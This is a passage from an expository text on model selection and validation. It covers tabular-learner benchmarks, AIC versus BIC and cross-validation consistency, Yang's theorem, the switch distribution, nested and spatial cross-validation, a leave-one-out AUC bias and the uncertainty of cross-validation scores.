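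One can instead treat the whole combination as a data-only algorithm with a fixed inductive bias. But nobody has written that bias down, so researchers have to discover it by experiment. A Bayesian could describe it as a prior, the distribution over rules that random weights produce, though few users would claim that this prior expresses their beliefs.

A user can still check a finished network without understanding its inductive bias. If the network is tested on 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality puts its risk within 0.014 of its error rate on those images, with 95 per cent confidence. This requires i.i.d. data but no assumption about the hypothesis class. It does not guarantee that the same architecture and training procedure will work on the next problem, so the user has to rely on how well that combination has worked on other problems.

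### Which learners win on which tables

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compiled such a record for tables, where each row is a case and each column a feature. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 and compared 16 learners. The main competitors were neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and pretrained models. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A pretrained model such as TabPFNv2 has already learned from many other tables, so it can take a new training set as input and predict without further training. Some of the researchers had developed methods in the comparison, including TabPFNv2.

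| Comparison | Best method |
|---|---|
| Best single version of each learner after tuning | CatBoost (boosted trees) |
| Weighted average of several tuned versions | TabM (neural network), followed by LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (neural network) |
| 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features | TabPFNv2 (pretrained) |

TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP would all have ranked below CatBoost without the averaging. A combination of all the learners beat each one alone, so the lower-ranked methods captured something that the top-ranked ones missed.

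Pretrained models have since taken the lead on the full benchmark. In a ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the pretrained model Kumo-Tabular wins 94.6 per cent of its comparisons with other methods, but its average rank is 6.2, and switching to the best method for each dataset would reduce error by 4.4 per cent on average. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of another pretrained model, puts the same reduction for that model at 7.0 per cent over all 51 datasets and 9.0 per cent on the 36 smallest.

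Results on broader collections of datasets are more mixed. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested trees, neural networks and pretrained models on 3,030 datasets and found that none consistently outperformed the others, although the study predates the newest pretrained models. In *TabBioMed* (2026), which covers 94 biomedical datasets, pretrained models were among the five best methods on 88, often alongside trees and simple baselines.

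For small and medium-sized tables with i.i.d. data, a single learner now comes fairly close to the best available method on most problems. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because Erickson and colleagues kept only datasets that people had published for real prediction tasks. They excluded artificial data, where one would look for problems designed to defeat a particular learner.

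The result also does not show that a general preference for simplicity is enough. Ordinary neural networks needed tuning and averaging to match boosted trees, while TabPFNv2 gained its advantage from the artificial tables its developers trained it on. Goldblum and colleagues describe this approach as mimicking Bayesian inference. The program that generates the tables serves as the prior, so the developers did write down many of their assumptions, but in that program rather than in the hypothesis class.

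## Cross-validation for prediction or for finding the true model

People use cross-validation to estimate how well a model will predict, as when they test a neural network on held-out images. Scientists also use it to decide which variables affect an outcome. These two goals can require different methods, even in ordinary linear regression with a correct model and unlimited data.

Suppose an agronomist records the yield of n plots, the rainfall on each, and the dose of a soil additive. A smaller model predicts yield from rainfall alone, and a larger one also uses the dose. The models are nested, meaning the smaller one is the larger one with the dose's coefficient fixed at zero. The agronomist might ask which fitted model will predict new yields better, or whether the additive has any effect. If the effect is real but tiny, only the larger model is true, yet the smaller one may predict better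 because estimating the dose's coefficient adds error.

### AIC, BIC and leave-one-out

The larger model always fits the data at hand at least as well, so a selection criterion has to charge for the extra coefficient. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) each choose the model with the lowest total:

AIC = 2 × (minimised log-loss) + 2k

BIC = 2 × (minimised log-loss) + k ln n

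Here k is the number of fitted parameters. Hirotugu Akaike derived AIC as an estimate of how far the fitted model is from the truth in KL divergence. Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 as an approximation to choosing the model with the highest posterior probability. With 1,000 cases, the penalty per parameter is 6.9 in BIC and 2 in AIC.

Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC in large samples. Syed (2011), in *A Review of Cross Validation and Adaptive Model Selection*, gives a short derivation for least squares. The error in predicting a left-out case equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the case influences its own fitted value. The values of h add up to k, so their average is k/n. If we replace each h by this average and write RSS for the sum of squared residuals, the leave-one-out score is about

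(RSS/n) / (1 − k/n)² ≈ (RSS/n) · (1 + 2k/n).

In large samples RSS/n is close to the noise variance σ², so multiplying the score by n/σ² gives about RSS/σ² + 2k. For normal noise with known variance, this is AIC plus a constant. Syed notes that the derivation only suggests the equivalence, while Stone's proof establishes it and also covers nonlinear models. According to *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014), cross-validation with a fixed number of folds also tends to behave like AIC.

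### Keeping an irrelevant variable

Suppose the additive has no effect. Including it still lowers the log-loss a little, because the dose happens to correlate with the noise. In large samples, the reduction in twice the log-loss follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. AIC keeps the additive if this reduction exceeds 2, and BIC if it exceeds ln n.

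| Cases | Probability that AIC keeps it | Probability that BIC keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |

More data do not make AIC less likely to keep an irrelevant variable, because neither the size of the accidental reduction nor the penalty changes with n. With ten irrelevant variables that are unrelated to one another, AIC keeps at least one of them 82 per cent of the time. If the additive has an effect, the reduction grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds either penalty. BIC is therefore consistent here, meaning that its probability of choosing the smallest true model tends to one, but AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation are not.

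*On Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Rivals and Personnaz, 1999) used this kind of problem to answer a claim that leave-one-out cross-validation escapes the no-free-lunch theorems. Rivals and Personnaz found that leave-one-out was much worse than standard statistical tests at selecting linear models.

However, an irrelevant variable does little harm to predictions. If the noise variance is 1, estimating one unnecessary coefficient from 10,000 cases adds about 0.0001 to the expected squared error. Guarantees for validation limit the risk of the chosen rule, so they can hold even if validation keeps choosing the wrong variables as the sample grows.

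### Holding out most of the data

Jun Shao showed in 1993 that cross-validation can select variables consistently if the held-out share of the data tends to one as the sample size n grows, while the number of training cases also keeps growing. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) restates the first condition as d/n → 1, where d is the number of held-out cases.

A short calculation shows why the share matters. If we average over every way of holding out d cases, then in large samples cross-validation keeps the additive when the chi-squared number exceeds

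1 + n/(n − d).

| Held out | Effective penalty | Probability of keeping an irrelevant variable |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 2 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 6 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 11 | 0.0009 |

A coefficient estimated from fewer cases is less accurate, so an irrelevant variable worsens the held-out predictions more and is easier to detect. If the share of cases used for training stays fixed as the data grow, the probability of choosing the wrong variables levels off above zero. To match BIC's penalty, the agronomist would train on about 170 of 1,000 plots, or about 1,220 of 10,000, and then refit the chosen equation to all the plots.

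Common practice does the reverse and trains on most of the data. A smaller increase in the share held out can also help. In simulations, Breiman and Spector (1992) found that five-fold cross-validation, which holds out 20 per cent of the data at a time, selected and evaluated regression models better than leave-one-out.

Shao's condition applies when comparing correct models of fixed size, whose risks differ very little. *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures* (2008) shows that the condition is unnecessary if at least one of the competing methods converges at the slower rate typical of flexible curve fitting. The training and held-out sets can then be similar in size, and sometimes the training set can be much larger.

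Another approach keeps an ordinary split but changes the rule for choosing a model. The method in *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) retains every candidate that no other candidate beats by a statistically significant margin on held-out data, then picks the simplest. If the additive is irrelevant, the test usually retains the smaller model, and the method picks it because it is simpler. If the additive matters, the smaller model's disadvantage becomes significant with enough data, and the test rejects it. The method is consistent for linear regression if the test's permitted error rate falls to zero more slowly than 1/n. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) extends this result to the usual K-fold scheme, for which choosing the candidate with the lowest score is inconsistent.

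### Yang's theorem

Consistent selection can make predictions worse. Suppose there are 10,000 plots, the noise variance is 1, and the dose is uncorrelated with rainfall and scaled to have variance 1. Let θ be the additive's true coefficient. On average, dropping the additive adds θ² to the squared error of each prediction, while always keeping it adds 0.0001. The table shows the expected added error, multiplied by 10,000, when the agronomist uses AIC or BIC to choose.

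| True coefficient θ | Always keep | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.79 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.27 | 5.13 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

BIC is best when the additive is irrelevant and does almost as well as the others when the effect is large. For effects in between, it often drops a variable that would have improved the predictions. Its worst case in this example is 2.8/n with 100 plots, 5.2/n with 10,000 and 7.7/n with a million. The worst case for AIC is about 1.65/n at every sample size.

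A method is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case expected error shrinks as fast as any method's, up to a constant factor. The best possible rate here is 1/n, which AIC achieves and BIC misses by a factor that grows like ln n. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that any consistent selection rule misses the optimal rate by a factor that grows without limit.

This is because very small effects are hard to distinguish from zero. Suppose θ = c/√n, with c fixed. However large n is, the data look much as they would if θ were zero. A consistent rule's probability of keeping the additive tends to zero when θ = 0, so it must also tend to zero when θ = c/√n. Dropping the additive then adds about c²/n to the error, and c can be as large as one likes. Cross-validation that meets Shao's condition and the method based on confidence sets both have this added error because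 they are consistent.

The theorem concerns the worst coefficient at each sample size, which moves closer to zero as n grows. For any fixed non-zero θ, BIC eventually keeps the additive nearly every time and predicts as well as the larger model. The theorem may therefore seem unimportant to someone who cares about one fixed θ and very large samples. It matters more to someone with 10,000 plots who doesn't know whether θ is 0.03.

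Less demanding combinations are still possible. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) distinguishes Yang's question from the question of whether a method can be both consistent and efficient. A method is efficient if its loss approaches that of the best candidate. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) proposes a criterion intended to have both properties for autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values. Yang also designed a form of cross-validation that chooses between AIC and BIC, and proved that in large samples it selects whichever predicts better.

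### Switching models as the data grow

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, traced the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. They forecast the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two Bayesian models. One used only the previous character, and the other used the previous two.

The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits in total log-loss. The more complex model predicted better after that, but took until about character 310,000 to close the gap. Bayesian averaging weights each model by how well it has predicted all the data so far, so it kept favouring the simpler model until then and incurred about 40,000 bits more log-loss than the more complex model over that stretch.

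Their remedy, the switch distribution, puts a prior on sequences of models instead of single models. For example, one sequence uses the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the more complex one after that. Bayes's rule updates the weights of these sequences as usual. On the novel, the switching forecaster began to follow the more complex model almost as soon as that model became the better predictor.

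Allowing a switch adds little to the forecaster's total loss. Van der Pas and Grünwald use a simplified version for two models in which the switch can happen only at outcome 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. One of their priors gives a switch at outcome 2ⁱ a weight of 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). For a switch at outcome 131,072 (2¹⁷), this weight is 1/342. By the log-loss guarantee for Bayesian inference, the forecaster's total loss is therefore at most 8.4 bits higher than if it had been set in advance to switch there.

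van Erven and colleagues proved that selection by switching is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. As in Doob's theorem, there may be exceptions to which the prior gives probability zero. They also proved that forecasts averaged over the sequences achieve the optimal worst-case rate in some problems where no candidate is true, if one adds up the risk over all sample sizes so far.

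A histogram with about n^(1/3) bins for n observations, or 100 bins for a million, estimates a smooth density at the optimal rate of convergence. But under this rule the number of bins keeps growing with n even if the true density is uniform. The switch distribution achieves the same rate and still eventually selects a single bin when the density is uniform.

This result concerns the risk summed over sample sizes, while Yang's theorem concerns the risk at a single sample size. Van Erven and colleagues suspected that this difference explains the apparent contradiction. A fixed θ can be hard to detect only over a limited range of sample sizes, but Yang's theorem allows a new θ for every n.

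van der Pas and Grünwald later analysed the ordinary risk for two nested models from a broad family that includes normal and coin-tossing models. In their setting, switching misses the optimal rate by a factor of about ln ln n. This still grows without limit, as Yang's theorem requires, but extremely slowly. At a million cases ln ln n is 2.6, while the corresponding factor for BIC, ln n, is 13.8. These figures leave out constants, so they do not show that switching predicts five times as well.

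They also found that the switch criterion has an advantage for researchers who decide when to stop collecting data by looking at the results. Someone who keeps adding cases until AIC prefers the larger model will eventually get that result, even if the smaller model is true. With the switch criterion, if the smaller model is true and is a single distribution, such as a fair coin, the evidence ratio against it has at most a 1/20 probability of ever reaching 20.

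A Bayesian could object that the original models for the novel were poor. If the text had been drawn from the ordinary Bayesian average, the probability of that average losing to the switching forecaster by 40,000 bits would be at most 2^(−40,000), by the same argument that makes hypercompression improbable under a correct model. Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the right response was to find a better model or prior. Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, suggests hierarchical modelling. The forecasts for each pair of characters could then start from those for the last character alone, which would remove much of the complex model's early disadvantage. Van Erven and colleagues reply, much as Grünwald and van Ommen do about misspecified regression, that people often have to work with imperfect models.

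### When no candidate is true

Defenders of AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation argue that consistency is irrelevant in practice because no candidate is exactly true. If every variable has some effect, however small, the smallest true model includes them all, and selecting it requires no data. If even that model is false, there is no true model to find. Each fitted candidate still has a risk, so prediction remains a well-defined goal.

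BIC's good properties depend on there being a true model of fixed size. Shao discusses a 1979 example of Stone's in which the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose an agronomist measures four plots on each of many farms. The noise variance is 1, and the farms' true average yields also have a variance of 1. Estimating a separate average for each farm gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while using one common average gives about 1. The separate averages reduce twice the log-loss by about 5 per extra parameter, so AIC selects them. BIC does too for up to about 37 farms, but with more farms its penalty of ln n per parameter exceeds 5, and it typically selects the common average, a false model with about four times the error.

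Van Erven and colleagues reject the claim that consistency is irrelevant. They argue that some variables have no effect on an outcome, and that establishing this may be a scientist's main purpose. Their argument is convincing when an effect of exactly zero is plausible, as with a chemically inert additive, but weaker for survey data, where almost every variable is slightly correlated with every other.

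Identification can be a well-defined goal even without a true model. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) notes that one can try to identify the method whose risk falls fastest as data accumulate. Burnham and Anderson, who favour AIC, conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on what the user assumes about reality and what the analysis is for.

Whether one of the candidate models is true is a poor guide to whether AIC or BIC will predict better. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) reports simulations in which AIC was much more accurate even though one candidate was true, and others in which BIC was much more accurate even though the true model had infinitely many parameters. The paper proposes an index, calculated from the data, that measures how clearly one model stands out at the current sample size. BIC tended to predict better when the index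 was high, and AIC when it was close to 1.

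## Cross-validation with many candidates or dependent data

Validation guarantees that the chosen rule is nearly as good as the best candidate (see the first section), provided the held-out cases are independent of the training cases. The guarantee is useful only if there are not too many candidates for the number of held-out cases. Users often break both conditions. Many also treat the chosen rule's held-out score as a forecast of its performance on new cases, which the guarantee does not cover.

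### The best of many scores

Suppose 1,000 candidates all guess yes-or-no labels by coin toss. Each has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but its score on 50 held-out cases is typically about 7 points above or below that. On average, the best of the 1,000 scores is 72.5 per cent.

| Coin-tossing candidates | Average best score, 50 held-out cases | Average best score, 5,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
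| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 52.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 83.0% | 53.4% |

No candidate here is better than any other, so choosing the winner does harm only if we believe its score. But a long list can also lead to a bad choice. If we add one candidate with a true accuracy of 65 per cent to the 1,000 guessers, it gets the highest score outright only about one time in nine with 50 held-out cases. With 500 held-out cases, it wins almost every time.

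The number of candidates grows fastest in variable selection, where every subset of the variables can be a candidate. With n variables and n cases, there are 2ⁿ subsets, and the bound on the excess risk is √(ln 2), or about 0.83, for every n. Predicting by coin toss never has an excess risk above 0.5, so the bound is uninformative.

### Overfitting the selection criterion

The candidates can also be settings of a single learning method, which a computer adjusts until the cross-validation score stops improving. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied how this affects a classifier based on kernel ridge regression. A simple version of the kernel has one scale setting, and a more flexible version has one for each feature. The simple kernel is a special case of the flexible one, so the flexible kernel can't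 do worse with the best possible settings.

Cawley and Talbot chose the settings by leave-one-out squared error on 13 benchmark data sets, using many splits into training and test data. The table shows four of the data sets. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Data set | Training cases | Leave-one-out score, simple | Leave-one-out score, flexible | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
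| Heart | 170 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| German | 700 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On eight of the 13 data sets, the flexible kernel had the better leave-one-out score but the higher test error. Its test error was significantly lower only on the image data. With 13 or 20 scales to adjust, the search had many ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. In another experiment, with 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each, the average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

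Bayesian model selection had the same problem. Cawley and Talbot also tried Gaussian process classifiers, choosing the settings that made the data most probable. On the heart data, the flexible version made the data more probable but had a test error of 19.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for the simple one. They suggest remedies like those for ordinary overfitting, such as penalising extreme settings or stopping the search early. For very small data sets, they recommend a fully Bayesian approach that averages over the settings instead of choosing among them.

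### Nested cross-validation and the Lasso

Nested cross-validation corrects the winner's inflated score by testing the whole procedure, including the selection. The user divides the data into, say, ten outer folds. For each outer fold, the user runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine to choose a candidate, trains that candidate on all nine, and scores it on the fold left out. With the 1,000 coin-tossing candidates, the resulting score averages 50 per cent, because no outer fold influences the choice of the candidate scored on it.

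A common shortcut is to choose the settings once, using all the data, and then cross-validate with those settings fixed. Cawley and Talbot compared the two approaches for the simple kernel, which has only two settings. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets. On the breast cancer data it gave 26.3 per cent instead of 27.5, and on the thyroid data 3.7 instead of 4.3.

These differences are small but can decide a comparison. Cawley and Talbot found that three types of classifier performed about equally well when they chose the settings afresh for every training set. But when they evaluated one of the three with a different shortcut, which reuses the median of the settings chosen on the first five training sets, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

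The same precaution applies to variable selection. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that if the user selects variables before dividing the data, the held-out cases influence the selection, so cross-validation cannot measure its effect.

Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation, about 10,000 training runs with 100 candidates and ten folds at each level. Different outer folds may also choose different candidates, so the score measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than of a particular rule. Nesting also corrects only the score and doesn't make the selection more reliable.

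For variable selection, a shorter list of candidates helps. The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimises

total squared error + λ · Σ |weight|,

and this penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero. If the variables are uncorrelated, the Lasso moves every least-squares weight towards zero by the same amount and drops the variables whose weights reach it. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.35, −0.20 and 0.06 become 0.25, −0.10 and 0.

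The user might choose among 100 values of λ by cross-validation. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 variables, this reduces the number of candidates from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 100. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 0.83 to 0.07. The bound on the chosen rule's loss is now relative only to the best of those 100 candidates, so the Lasso is useful when one of them predicts well, as can happen when a few variables have large effects and the rest have almost none.

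### Neighbouring cases in different folds

Random folds can also separate related cases. Suppose a forester has measured the biomass of 500 pairs of adjacent plots. The two plots in a pair have the same biomass, but different pairs are unrelated. One rule predicts that a plot has the same biomass as the nearest measured plot. In random ten-fold cross-validation, a plot's partner is in the training data about 90 per cent of the time, and the prediction is then correct. The rule therefore appears to explain about 80 per cent of the variation in biomass. If the two plots in each pair are always in the same fold, the rule's squared error is twice that of predicting the average everywhere.

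In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Pierre Ploton and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data. The training data came from an inventory of 11.8 million trees. With random folds, the model appeared to predict more than half of the variation in biomass, but it predicted almost none when they separated the test plots from the training plots in space.

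Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatially separated folds can overestimate a map's error. If the plots are spread evenly over a region, most of the map is close to a plot, so testing only at distant places measures error on harder predictions than most of the map requires. In their own biomass experiment, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. It did poorly when the plots were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse. They recommend choosing test locations at random from the whole map, because the average error at those locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, however similar neighbouring places are.

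The right folds therefore depend on where the user will apply the predictions. Random folds reasonably imitate filling gaps between evenly spread plots, and separated folds imitate prediction in an unsurveyed region. Similarly, if a medical dataset has several scans per patient and the model will diagnose new patients, all the scans of one patient belong in the same fold.

### A bias within leave-one-out

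Leave-one-out cross-validation can mislead even when the data are i.i.d. Suppose five of ten patients have a disease, and a rule forecasts every patient's risk as the share of diseased patients in its training data. When we hold out a diseased patient, four of the other nine are diseased, so the forecast is 4/9. When we hold out a healthy patient, the forecast is 5/9. Every diseased patient therefore gets a lower forecast than every healthy one.

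A common score for such forecasts is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A rule that uses no information about the patients should have an AUC of 0.5, but leave-one-out gives this one an AUC of 0. With 1,000 patients the two forecasts differ by only about 0.001, but the AUC is still 0 because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. A rule that forecasts the negative of the training average gets a perfect AUC of 1.

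Counting errors does not cause the same problem because, unlike the AUC, it does not involve comparing forecasts from rules with different training sets. A rule that predicts whichever label is more common in its training data is wrong about all ten of these patients, but it would be right about six in a sample with six diseased patients and four healthy ones. If each label is a fair coin toss, the rule's leave-one-out accuracy averages 50 per cent over all possible samples, which is its true accuracy. The AUC of the training-average rule is 0 in every sample that contains both labels, so averaging over samples does not remove the error.

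Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied how this affects real learning methods. Many of these methods make forecasts close to the training average when the features have little predictive value. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, leave-one-out gave penalised logistic regression an average AUC of 0.23. For random forests and five-nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose forecasts are further from the training average, it was 0.48.

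The bias also leads users to choose too light a penalty, because a heavier penalty keeps the forecasts closer to the training average and so lowers the AUC further. With random data and the heaviest penalties, the AUC was 0. Nested cross-validation does not remove the bias if its outer loop leaves out one case at a time.

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more training case, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out case. In the example, the training set then always contains four diseased and four healthy patients, so every forecast is 1/2 and the AUC is 0.5. They tested this on 49 real data sets, using 50 cases from each. The median AUC of penalised logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses the gains were smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021.

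Holding out several cases at a time also avoids the bias if every fold has exactly the same share of positives. Five-case folds were unbiased when 20 per cent of the cases were positive, but not when 10 per cent were, because each fold would have needed half a positive case. For numerical outcomes, removing one more case usually can't restore the average exactly, so the correction only reduces the bias.

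### Which risk the score estimates

A user who cross-validates a method and then trains it on all the data usually wants to know the risk of the resulting rule. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed that for least squares the cross-validation score estimates this risk less well than it estimates the average risk of the rules the method would produce from other data sets of the same size.

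If the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, then for fixed features the residuals (the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values) are independent of the fitted weights. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, and the risk of the fitted rule depends only on its weights, so the score carries no information about whether this data set produced unusually good or bad weights. If two agronomists use the same rainfall and doses on different plots, so that only the noise differs, each could estimate the risk of their own equation just as well from the other's cross-validation score.

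The difference between the two targets is negligible when there are many cases and few features, but it matters when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of cases. The proof covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, the score was weakly correlated with the risk of the fitted rule. A test on separate held-out data, like the one described earlier for neural networks, does estimate the risk of one particular rule, as long as the user does not retrain it afterwards.

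### How uncertain the score is

The usual error bar for a cross-validation score is the standard deviation of the n held-out errors divided by √n. This would be right if the errors were independent, but they are dependent because every case is used for both training and testing. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula based on a single run of cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every distribution.

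With m cases in each fold, the true variance of the score is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. For 100 cases in ten folds, this is 0.01σ² + 0.09ω + 0.90γ. If any two errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance is about twice what the usual formula gives.

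Estimating this variance requires combining squared errors and products of pairs of errors. A squared error has expected value σ² + μ², and a product has expected value ω + μ² or γ + μ², where μ is the unknown expected error. To match the formula above, the total weights on the three types of term must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, but the weights would have to add up to 0 to cancel μ². If the errors were independent, ω and γ would be zero, and the weights on the products could take whatever values cancel μ². Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds does not help, because every repetition uses the same data.

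The theorem rules out only a formula that is exactly right on average in every case, so an approximate one could still be good enough. But in experiments with 30-feature regressions, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the correlations can cause an error as large as the variance itself. With outliers in the data, this was true even with about 20 examples per feature.

Bates and colleagues measured the effect on confidence intervals. In one simulation, they fitted a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty to 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10 per cent.

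Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it measures uncertainty rather than choosing settings. It sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the others, and compares the score with the average error on the fold set aside. The squared difference includes noise because that fold is small, but this noise can be estimated and subtracted. The remainder, averaged over many random splits, estimates how far cross-validation scores typically are from the true risk. In the same simulation, the new intervals missed 13 or 14 per cent of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones.

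A score can be too uncertain to report as an estimate of risk and still be good enough for choosing between two candidates. Bates and colleagues cite results by Yang and by Stefan Wager showing that comparing models is in some sense an easier task for cross-validation. Both candidates are tested on the same held-out cases, so an unusually hard set raises both error rates. Suppose two fixed rules are both wrong on 18 of 100 held-out cases, and one is also wrong on one other case and the other on nine. Their error rates are 19 and 27 per cent, each with a standard error of about 4 points. The difference of 8 points has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 5.9 if the rules had been tested on separate sets of 100 cases.
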